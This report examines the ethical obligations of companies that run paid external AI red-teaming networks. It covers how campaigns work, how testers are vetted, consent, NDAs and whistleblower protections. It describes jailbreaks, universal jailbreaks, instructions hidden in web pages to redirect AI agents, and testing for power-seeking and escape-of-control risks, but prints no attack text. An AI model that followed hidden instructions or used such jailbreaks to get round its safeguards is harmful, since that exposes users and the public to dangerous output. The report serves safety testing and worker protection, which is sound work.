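# Ethical obligations of a company that runs a paid, continuous network of external AI red-teamers

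## How paid red-teaming networks work and why they create duties

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or unsafely in order to find its faults. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or may hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page will follow them. Companies that build AI models do some of this with their own staff. Several also use outsiders, and some keep a paid group of them whom they call on repeatedly. Ordinary employment and software testing practices do not fully settle what such a company owes to the testers, the users of its models and the public.

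The operator is the company that recruits, pays and directs the network, and a participant is an outside person who tests for it. Some operators are developers that test their own models, and their networks are developer-run. Others are intermediaries, which developers pay to test their models.

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the American military of the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. Computer security later adopted the practice. The term's meaning in AI is still unsettled, even within one company. In 2023 OpenAI used it for everything from open exploration of a model's abilities to automated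 attacks, and admitted a risk of false assurances. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) kept the term for stress tests of particular safeguards. It used "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists judge how far a model would help a novice with, for example, a biological weapon. Both kinds of work put an outsider in front of a model that may produce dangerous material, so they create similar duties.

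### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign is a single testing project with a stated model, scope and period. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs one. Its example of DALL-E 3, a model that generates images from text, shows how a campaign starts and ends.

Company staff first draw up a threat model, a ranked account of what could go wrong. For each area, they ask what the risk is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it, then use the answers to decide whom to invite. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and biased portrayals, so it wanted people with experience of those. Participants can later add to the threat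 model.

The operator must also decide which version of the model red-teamers will see. An early snapshot without safety measures shows the model's underlying capabilities, but it is awkward to use, and the results may be out of date by launch. Later versions have some or all of the safeguards. Testing a released model gives the most accurate picture, because it includes the monitoring and enforcement that ordinary users encounter, but by then those users have also been exposed to its faults. Red-teamers are also likely to read more disturbing material when the model has fewer safeguards.

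Participants then receive instructions and access to the model. The instructions may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the most important risks and the format for reports. Exploratory campaigns let participants choose what to test, while structured ones specify the subject and the kind of attacker to imitate. Access may be through the ordinary product, a programming interface (API) that accepts scripted requests, or a special platform that displays several answers side by side. A participant's documented report of a fault is called a finding. It usually contains the prompt, the model's answer, a category, and a severity rating with notes explaining it. Participants therefore have to read and judge the model's answers as well as attack the model.

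The company's staff then compare each finding with existing policy and, where no policy fits, decide whether to write one. Participants in the DALL-E 3 campaign exposed gaps around misinformation and self-harm imagery. They also found jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) that produced sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts based on some of theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote the offending ones. OpenAI could easily repeat this test, so a participant's prompts may stay in use long after the participant has left.

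When a repeatable test finds a fault, someone still has to fix it. Majumdar and colleagues want operators to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has caused no new problems. They argue that red-teaming without this process is a performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a published account of that model family's tests, risks and safeguards, describes a recent case that followed such a process. Starting on 3 June 2026, four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards as reports came in and had mitigated all of these findings by launch. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further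 testing to find similar ones. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it has dealt with everything its paid testers found while many faults remain undiscovered.

### Three networks

OpenAI runs its own Red Teaming Network, which began as a list of individuals. In its 2023 call for members, OpenAI proposed replacing one-off engagements before big launches with a group of experts it could consult throughout a model's development. It sought expertise in fields ranging from chemistry and child safety to steganography (hiding messages), and applicants didn't need experience with language models. Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI would pay them for the projects they joined and have them work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but it might not invite them to work on every model.

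Applications to the Network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote that it might open further rounds, but none appears to have followed, and its page still carried the closing notice in November 2026. *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI's later invitation to researchers, still included the Network among the company's existing means of testing. It is harder to tell how active the Network is today. In 2026 OpenAI wrote of "long standing relationships" with outside red-teaming organisations and praised the knowledge that their testers build up from one launch to the next. It did not name the four organisations that tested GPT-5.6. If OpenAI now relies mainly on firms for continuity, testers work under both a firm and the developer, and it is less clear which is responsible for their welfare.

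Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. It has two parts, and the first is research funding. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the launch announcement, describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no required results. This funding raises few of the ethical questions this report covers. The second part is operational and much closer to OpenAI's Network. Microsoft is assembling specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack to take part directly in red-teaming where its own staff lack the expertise. It announced no terms for these specialists and did not say whether it will pay them.

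Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, is an intermediary that serves developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since September 2024 it has run the Arena, a public online contest in which people compete for prize money by tricking AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the Arena's community at about 15,000 people. That figure counts participants in its channel on the chat service Discord, so the number who regularly test models is presumably smaller. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were able and willing to take part as the targets changed from chatbots to agents, which take more technical skill to attack.

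Models in the public Arena have their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants under NDAs sometimes work with models that have no guardrails. When the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026, it added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to be invited to real testing engagements. The contest therefore also recruits testers, and a person could move gradually from a hobby into hazardous work without ever clearly taking a job.

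### What payment, continuity and outside status add

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that red-teaming is a kind of labour as well as a method of evaluation. Payment makes this hard to deny. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and any of them could abandon an unpleasant prompt without losing a fee. A paid participant has accepted a task and may lose money by stopping. The operator has bought the right to direct the work, so it owes participants clear terms, the agreed pay and reasonable precautions, as people who direct work ordinarily do. These duties still apply when the operator offers rewards other than money or pays only some participants. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies have rewarded outside experts with prestige, API credits and job opportunities, and a contest pays only its winners.

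Continuity matters partly because exposure to harmful material accumulates. The nearest evidence comes from content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media, where repeated exposure has led to documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder and to lawsuits against employers. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on red-teamers themselves. The comparison needs care because moderation can be a full-time job, while a member of OpenAI's Network might work five hours a year. But a skilled participant may work for several operators, none of which sees that person's total exposure.

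A standing network also makes its members dependent on the company. Members who hope for another project but have no promise of one have a reason not to refuse a distressing task or complain about the terms. OpenAI told applicants that it would select for "the right fit" and emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. That is sensible for coverage, but members who hear nothing can't know why.

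Outside status gives the tests much of their value. Ahmad and colleagues note that independent experts bring knowledge a company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. The same independence leaves participants without the protections that employees usually have. A salaried red-teamer has an income between campaigns and sometimes an assistance programme with mental health support, whereas volunteers and crowdworkers get whatever the organiser chooses to provide. Gillespie and colleagues warn that the work becomes harder to trace and protect when companies distribute it around the world. They also note that an employee may be in no position to refuse a red-teaming request. An outside participant can refuse on paper, but is less free to do so the more they need the next invitation.

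### Three grounds for the duties

Whoever directs hazardous work owes care to the people who do it. An operator chooses the subject, the model version and the instructions, and it knows the hazard. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups. A company that foresees a harm and can reduce it at reasonable cost should do so. This moral argument is strong, but legal protection is less consistent because many countries protect employees more fully than independent contractors. The argument is also weaker where control is divided. In a private arena, the intermediary runs the test and the developer supplies the model, so each can claim the other is responsible.

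Research with human subjects has stricter rules, whose principles the Belmont Report set out for the United States in 1979. People must know what they are agreeing to, agree freely and be able to stop without penalty. Red-teaming resembles such research because one party exposes another to risk to gain knowledge that will mostly benefit third parties. But red-teamers are studying the model, so the formal rules often won't apply. It is also hard to get informed consent to risks that nobody has foreseen. During testing of GPT-4o, which can converse aloud, participants found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Few people would have thought to list that risk on a consent form, since the testing was meant to discover such behavior.

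A network also creates duties to the public, which relies on the tests but cannot inspect them. Developers cite red-teaming when they launch products, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it invites outside experts partly to foster trust. A company that encourages this reliance owes the public honest testing, action on the results and an accurate account of both. It must also keep the tests from doing damage, now that the targets are agents that can act. Gray Swan, for example, runs its tests in simulated environments and bars participants who ignore a misbehaving agent. It is hard to say how far the duty to the public extends, because users have no contract with an intermediary, whose client is the developer, and even a diligent campaign misses faults. The public can fairly demand candour and effort, but not a faultless model.

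These obligations usually support each other, since people who are exhausted or afraid to complain are unlikely to test well, but they conflict over secrecy. A working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, so Ahmad and colleagues call for tight control over who learns of it. Gillespie and colleagues, however, think that support from people in similar roles, and from family and friends, may be one of the best protections a red-teamer has. They add that NDAs have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions. A contract that protects users can therefore also isolate the red-teamer. The conflict is limited, though, because users need the wording of an attack to stay secret but gain nothing when a red-teamer keeps quiet about nightmares or unpaid hours. OpenAI's 2023 call offered members the chance to discuss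 general practices and findings with one another, so a network can, at least in design, stay confidential without isolating its members.

Careful drafting will not remove every conflict. The material most likely to harm participants, such as anything to do with child exploitation, is often what users most need someone to find. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated attacks will spare people much of the unpleasant reading, while Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their care. Rotation also creates a conflict, because bringing in new participants spreads the exposure and widens the range of attacks, while inviting the same people back retains their skill and protects their income. An operator that stops inviting someone for their own good, without asking them, meets its duty of care but ignores the principle of consent.

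## Choosing and vetting participants

An operator's duties begin when it chooses participants, before it signs a contract or pays anyone. It needs people who can find faults, will not misuse a dangerous model or what they learn from it, and have no outside interest that would distort their testing. The group also needs backgrounds varied enough to notice harms that any one member would miss. OpenAI's criteria for its Network covered most of this. The company looked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical ability. It also wanted members of underrepresented groups, people from many parts of the world and speakers of more than one language.

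These aims often conflict. A virologist who can tell a working laboratory protocol from nonsense is also better placed than most people to misuse one, and probably has research that would benefit from early access. The easiest way to find trustworthy people is to recruit through people the operator already knows, but this fills the network with colleagues of existing members. Requiring long experience in red-teaming also narrows the network, because the field is young. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), more than half had less than a year's experience. Nor can an operator ensure variety by scoring applicants one at a time, because a tenth English-speaking security researcher may outscore the only Hausa speaker but add less to the group.

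Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, a sales page, promises clients private testers chosen for "demonstrated results, not resumes". Anyone can build such a record in the public Arena, and Gray Swan counts writers, lawyers and students with no formal background among its best red-teamers. Selecting on results is fairer to people without degrees or contacts, although it favours those with free hours to compete. But skill at making models misbehave is no evidence that someone can be trusted with a model that has no safeguards, which is presumably why Gray Swan vets people separately for its private arenas.

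### Five checks

**Identity.** For a public contest, the operator mainly needs to know that each account belongs to one adult. Gray Swan's rules for the Arena, in a June 2025 version, required participants to be at least 18 and allowed them to register only once. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. It runs through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Participants must open their Anthropic account with a HackerOne email alias, which ties activity to an accepted participant but does not prove who that person is. An operator should verify a person's legal name before giving them a model without safeguards.

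**Expertise.** OpenAI has run its Bio Bounty Program as an ongoing private scheme since July 2026, and asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience (OpenAI, 2026). For an earlier round that year, it sought people with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosafety, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. An affiliation is easy to confirm, but independent researchers may not have one, so they need another way to show competence, such as past findings or a short paid trial on a safeguarded model.

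**Sanctions and export rules.** Gray Swan's 2025 rules excluded participants from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its separate bounty on ordinary security flaws excludes anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions. Nationality can matter as well as residence. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that Anthropic complied by removing access for everyone. An operator has little choice about such rules, but it can tell the people affected that the law excludes them and that they are not under suspicion. It should also record which languages and regions it has lost, and look for speakers of those languages who live elsewhere.

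**Outside interests.** Gray Swan requires entrants to warrant that they know of no contract, including one with a past or present employer, that conflicts with its terms. This protects Gray Swan from legal claims but does not reveal whether an entrant works for a rival of the company whose model is under attack. To find out, the operator has to ask about employers, clients, investments and research in the area of the campaign.

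Reference checks come last because they take time and involve third parties. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both combined invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" with open applications. A place on such a list works as a reference, and open applications keep selection from being limited to people already on it. Referees can be most useful on narrow questions, such as whether an applicant has handled confidential or hazardous material responsibly. An operator may also screen applicants for psychological risk in order to protect them, but should not treat their answers as evidence of bad character.

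### Matching the checks to the access

A red-teamer who attacks a released chatbot has little access that an ordinary user lacks, so checking their criminal record would achieve almost nothing. Closer checks are easier to justify when red-teamers have more access. Anthropic gave a reason when it published the cybersecurity rules for its model Claude Fable 5: writing an exploit may be routine professional work or a crime, depending on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic expected to block such requests from everyone until it could better restrict access to people it knew to be legitimate. Good vetting can therefore allow work that a developer would otherwise have to forbid.

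OpenAI already uses levels of this kind. Its public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and directs people who want to look for them to private campaigns. The company reserves Daybreak Red, one tier of its cybersecurity models, for closely governed work such as red-teaming (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). OpenAI normally gives outside assessors models that are public or nearly ready for release. It provides "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer even harmful requests, only when a test requires them.

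For levels of access like those that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a proportionate set of checks might look like this, with each row adding to the one above:

| Access | What the participant gains | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, public contest | Little beyond ordinary use | Age, one account per person, sanctions rules |
| Released model, private campaign on a dangerous subject | The test questions and any working jailbreak | Name, relevant experience, declaration of interests |
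| Unreleased model with safeguards | Commercial secrets and early knowledge of faults | Verified identity, export rules, fuller declaration |
| Model without safeguards | Dangerous answers on request | References, a second reviewer, monitored sessions |

The operator should repeat the vetting when someone moves up a level. Otherwise, a person who joined through a beginners' contest could reach hazardous material having passed only an age check.

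### Why most flagged applicants are innocent

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a network and 5 of them intend harm. A screening check catches 80% of the ill-intentioned and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 4 of the 5, along with about 50 of the 995 honest applicants. Of the 54 people flagged, about 50 are innocent, and the chance that any one of them means harm is

4 ÷ (4 + 50) ≈ 7%.

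The check is fairly accurate, but honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones by so much that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave about 25 honest people flagged alongside the same 4 dishonest ones.

The check reduces the share of ill-intentioned people from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950, since about 946 people pass and only one of them is ill-intentioned. But that one person may cause serious damage, so an operator still has to limit and monitor access after vetting.

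A human reviewer can clear most of the applicants who were wrongly flagged. If the reviewer looked at different evidence and were as accurate as the original check, they would confirm about 3 of the 4 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones, so more than half of the final rejections would be justified. On average, though, nearly 2 of the 5 ill-intentioned applicants would get in, instead of 1. An operator can accept that for a contest on safeguarded models. For a model without safeguards, it may reasonably turn away anyone it cannot clear, provided it remembers that most of them have done nothing wrong. The review helps only if it is independent of the original check. If software flags someone for having no university affiliation, and the reviewer sees only that the affiliation is missing, the reviewer will probably repeat the mistake.

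An average error rate can also hide unfairness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 honest applicants have foreign qualifications or little trace online, and the check wrongly flags 15% of them but just under 4% of the rest. The overall error rate is 5%, but this group receives about 30% of the false flags. It is also likely to include many of the people a network most needs for variety.

These numbers are invented, but any network with few bad applicants will face the same problem, so a person should make the final decision. OpenAI's job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* assigns the review of bounty applications to someone with at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such an expert can judge competence well but may need help judging trustworthiness.

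Operators should also tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Anthropic made one of its programmes invitation-only so that it could answer submissions promptly, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Someone it turned away for lack of capacity could easily have mistaken the refusal for a judgement of their character. An operator can at least name the kind of reason: lack of capacity, too little expertise, a legal bar, a conflict of interest or a security concern. It may have to withhold the details of a security concern, since they could help an attacker pass vetting. Even then, the applicant should be able to correct factual errors and appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

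Finally, the operator should collect little personal data and delete it early. OpenAI kept unsuccessful applicants to its GPT-5.5 bounty in consideration for later groups, and when the programme became permanent it told past applicants that they need not reapply. This is convenient, but applicants can't tell whether they have been rejected or are still waiting, and the company has a reason to hold their details indefinitely. It would be better to ask applicants whether they want to stay on file, and for how long. Operators can record that someone passed an identity check without keeping a copy of the passport. A list of people who are good at extracting information about biological weapons would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services, so it needs protection. Anthropic forbids members of its biology bounty to reveal who else takes part.

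Background checks need similar restraint. In its advertisement, OpenAI commits to considering qualified job applicants with arrest or conviction records, in line with local fair-chance laws. An operator could apply the same rule to outside participants, even where the law doesn't require it.

### The advantage of early access

Even a trustworthy participant can benefit unfairly from the work. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners." They note that red-teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model may give them a head start. They say the problem should be addressed but do not prescribe how.

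A participant whose company sells software that filters prompts can learn months before launch that a popular model is weak against a certain attack, and have a product ready on the day. An academic can prepare experiments in the same period and publish before anyone else has access. Neither has cheated, but both gain an advantage over competitors who weren't invited. Participants' interests may also bias their testing. Someone who sells defences has a reason to exaggerate a fault, while someone who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to play it down. Such hopes are realistic, since Gray Swan says it has connected dozens of participants to contracts and jobs.

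OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain a partial remedy. They forbid outside assessors from using confidential information, "commercially or otherwise", except to do the work, although assessors can seek approval for non-commercial research. This prohibits obvious exploitation, but assessors will still remember which line of research looked promising, and a breach would be hard to prove.

Declarations of interest help if participants make them before every campaign, because interests change. The company can then exclude participants only from the tests where they have a conflict. For example, someone who sells prompt filters could sit out tests of the model's filters and still examine its medical advice. A network that barred everyone with a conflict of interest would have to exclude most working experts, and would probably encourage the others not to disclose their conflicts.

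Rotation spreads the advantage among more people, but bounty programmes tend to favour people who have already taken part. Anthropic moved participants from its first 2025 programme straight into the next, and OpenAI's list of trusted red-teamers gives its members a similar advantage. An operator could keep its experienced people and still reserve a stated share of places, perhaps a third, for newcomers. If the operator also published how many participants in each campaign were new, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

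### Who is left out

For GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online services. Gillespie and colleagues compare this kind of selection with early social media, when platforms that relied on their own employees to judge harm often underestimated what women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities faced. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that GPT-4's testers made the same mistake.

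For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. The practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also point out that institutions in the Global North create most such collections, largely in English. They cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English, a bias that a team would miss if it wrote every prompt in the standard dialect.

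A narrow network may also misjudge the severity of the faults it finds. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did. Such ratings affect which findings a developer fixes first. The difference doesn't show which group is right, but when the harm is an insult, the people it targets have a strong claim to be heard.

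*STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models, treats lived experience as a form of expertise. It recruits evenly across demographic groups, and people with the relevant expertise judge each attack. A broader approach is to hold open events. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise, run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that was open to all residents and invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. A later challenge in Singapore tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Open events suit safeguarded models and could be a route into a paid network. They cannot supply the varied testers missing from tests of unsafeguarded models, where vetting is strictest and variety is hardest to achieve.

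Inclusion can burden the people included. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can easily become transactional. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that companies may consult affected groups without giving them any power over decisions. An operator that recruits someone partly for their identity should therefore say so and let them help define the harms under test. It should also offer them other work, since a deaf lawyer, for example, may prefer to test legal advice.

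### Removal from the network

A standing network needs a way to remove members, and they should know the grounds for removal in advance. Reasonable grounds include leaking a jailbreak, using special access for anything except authorised testing, and hiding a serious conflict of interest. Gray Swan has a clear rule of this kind. It bans people who ignore a misbehaving agent, and according to Kahn, the ban also covers future competitions.

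The published rules are weaker on appeals. Gray Swan's 2025 terms made all judges' decisions final. Under its security bounty policy, Anthropic has "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it generally presumes good faith in those who follow the rules. A company that suspects misuse needs to act fast, but it can suspend access at once and still review the case properly. Within a few days, it should tell the participant which rule is at issue and what the evidence is, then hear a reply. Someone outside the campaign should make the decision. Because a red-teamer's job is to behave like an attacker, automated monitoring will wrongly flag many who did what the operator asked.

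No one should lose their place because a finding was embarrassing or delayed a launch. This rule is hard to enforce because an operator can stop inviting someone and call it rotation. The operator could record a reason for each decision not to reinvite someone, and have a person with no stake in the launch compare the treatment of members who reported severe faults with that of everyone else. If those members were invited less often, that would not prove retaliation, since specialists may just be waiting for a suitable project, but the operator should have to explain the difference. An intermediary faces extra pressure because its client may ask it to drop a troublesome tester. The intermediary should ask for the client's reasons in writing and give the tester the same chance to reply as in any other removal.

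## What participants agree to: consent, confidentiality and legal protection

Once an operator accepts a tester, it sends them a contract written by its lawyers, which the tester has little power to change. Outsiders rarely see the full text of these contracts, but Microsoft publishes its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, the contract for a programme that pays people to report security flaws. The guidelines, last updated on 20 November 2026, contain many of the clauses a red-teamer is likely to see. Bounty hunters choose their own targets and hours, though, so a term that is tolerable for them may be unfair to someone whose work the operator directs.

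### Consent before each campaign

A participant may belong to a network for years while the work changes. Someone who joins to check translations could later be invited to test whether a voice model will make sexual threats. Nobody could have described that campaign at enrolment, so signing the enrolment agreement is not informed consent to it. That agreement should cover only membership, and the operator should ask for consent before every campaign.

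The notice for a campaign should name the kinds of material the participant will probably read, see or hear, including the worst of it. It should give the expected hours and the end date, list the model's safeguards, and identify who will watch or record the sessions. Participants also need to know how the operator will use their prompts afterwards, since they may not be able to withdraw a prompt once it is part of an automated test.

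Secrecy makes informed consent harder because an operator may not want to describe an unreleased model to someone who might decline. But nobody should have to accept a job to find out what it involves. The operator can give notice in two stages. It first describes the hazard without identifying the product ("an image model that may show you graphic injuries"), which is enough for most people to decide whether they want to see such material. It then gives the details under a short NDA to those who are still interested.

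The contract should promise that members can decline a task without explanation and that declining won't affect later invitations. The right to decline means little if the operator quietly stops inviting people who use it. The operator can check this by comparing invitation rates for members who have and haven't declined tasks, as it would for members who report severe faults. Members may also feel unable to stop partway through a task if they would lose their pay, so someone who agrees to ten hours for a fixed fee and stops after four because the material is distressing should at least be paid for those four.

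Microsoft's bounty contract lets the company change its terms at any time and treats continued participation as acceptance. A bounty hunter can reread the terms before sending a report, but in a standing network the same clause could let the operator change members' rights in the middle of a campaign. When an operator needs to change its terms, it would be fairer to send members the new wording and apply it only to campaigns they accept afterwards.

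People may stop reading consent notices that arrive too often, so the operator can keep routine notices to a few lines and save longer ones for unfamiliar hazards. If a new hazard appears during a campaign, as it did when GPT-4o imitated its testers' voices, the operator should pause the affected work and ask testers for their consent again.

### Confidentiality with an end date

An operator has good reasons to want an NDA. Participants may learn about a product months before its launch, or know the wording of an attack that still works. If the operator is an intermediary, the secrets also belong to its client, who would not hand over a model without a promise of confidentiality.

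The risk to participants comes from NDAs that cover much more than this. OpenAI warned applicants to its Network that their involvement in projects might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". It added that membership wouldn't stop them from publishing their own research. It also said that it had published many red-teaming findings itself, though the company chooses which findings to publish and when.

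The warning applies to a participant's involvement as well as their findings. A participant who can't mention a project can't put it on a CV. An academic who comments on a model in the press may be unable to disclose that its developer once paid them to test it, although readers would want to know. Before launch, secrecy about who is involved can be reasonable because a specialist's name might reveal what the company is building. Some people who test models for biological weapons risks may also prefer to stay anonymous permanently. After launch, participants should be able to choose whether to disclose their involvement.

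A broad clause might read:

> The participant will never disclose any information about the company, its products or this engagement, including that the engagement exists.

A narrow clause treats different kinds of information differently:

> The participant will not reveal unreleased features of the model until the developer releases the model, or for two years if the developer does not release it. The participant will not publish a working attack until the developer has fixed the fault or the agreed publication date has passed, whichever comes first. The participant will keep instructions for causing mass harm confidential indefinitely. The participant may always discuss pay, hours and treatment, describe how the work affects their own health, report a suspected breach of the law to a public authority, and warn a public authority of a serious danger that the operator has failed to address.

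The narrow clause still has one permanent restriction, which covers information such as a recipe for a nerve agent, because it remains dangerous after the contract expires. Under the exceptions, a participant may tell a doctor or a partner what they have been reading, but may not share the prompt that produced it.

Microsoft's bounty terms are fairly close to the narrow clause. Researchers may describe a flaw in general terms once Microsoft has fixed it, and 30 days after the fix they may publish the details that would help attackers. But Microsoft decides when to fix the flaw, and a researcher who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the reward. If Microsoft never fixes it, the duty of silence never ends. The narrow clause prevents this by including an agreed publication date.

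Operators should leave out non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, because they don't protect users. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Red-teamers have no equity to lose, but an operator can pressure them in the same way by threatening to withhold a fee or not invite them back.

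### Reporting danger to the authorities

The exceptions in an NDA matter most where the law does not protect participants. The best-known American rules for AI whistleblowers, in California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), cover employees. According to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw, a frontier developer (one that trains models with extraordinary amounts of computing power) may not make a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The same text defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer could therefore ask an outside red-teamer to sign an NDA that SB 53 forbids it to use with the employee who runs the campaign.

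The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law's lack of protection for contractors particularly significant because AI companies frequently use them for red-teaming. The law doesn't protect outside firms that evaluate models either. The Institute thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees, but that wouldn't help someone who tests for ten hours a year. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft protected "employees and contractors", so the legislature narrowed the law before passing it.

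Even covered employees have limited protection. Unless the developer has broken the law, the danger they report must come from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Developers recruit specialist red-teamers to look for these dangers, but the red-teamers are not covered. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it includes contractors and has no such threshold.

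European law covers many more people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. This includes the self-employed, volunteers, people working under contractors and subcontractors, former workers, and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The breach can be at another organisation that the person dealt with through work, so someone who tests for an intermediary could report the developer.

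Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a person who reported a breach had to rely mainly on the authorities' promise of confidentiality, unless the report also fell under existing rules on matters such as product safety or privacy.

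The Directive still has gaps that matter to red-teamers. It covers breaches of EU law, but a model can be dangerous without breaching EU law. Companies must open their internal reporting channels to their workers but can choose whether to open them to contractors, who may report directly to a public authority instead. The Directive protects someone who goes to the press only in limited cases, such as when nobody has taken appropriate action on an earlier report by the deadline or when there is imminent danger to the public.

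Protection for whistleblowers also depends on location. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for people who work in AI, explain that EU law protects whistleblowers only if it governs their working relationship. They think this includes people in the EU with foreign contracts and people elsewhere with EU employment contracts. A red-teamer in Brazil with a Californian contract would probably have no protection. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that workers in the United States can use the EU's reporting channel but can't count on the EU to prevent retaliation. The contract clause that says which country's law applies may therefore determine whether a participant can safely report a breach.

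The U.S. Congress was still considering federal whistleblower protection in August 2026. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover current and former independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, which would include intermediaries. Participants could report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a responsible person at the company. A participant who reported a working jailbreak for biological weapons, and then saw the developer ignore it, might well qualify for protection. Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights.

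Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already named them. An occasional red-teamer would find either measure difficult to use. The 2025 bill forbids blacklisting, but someone who receives no more invitations may never learn why. Its double back pay would be a small sum for a person who earned a few hundred dollars a year, although a successful claimant could also recover legal costs.

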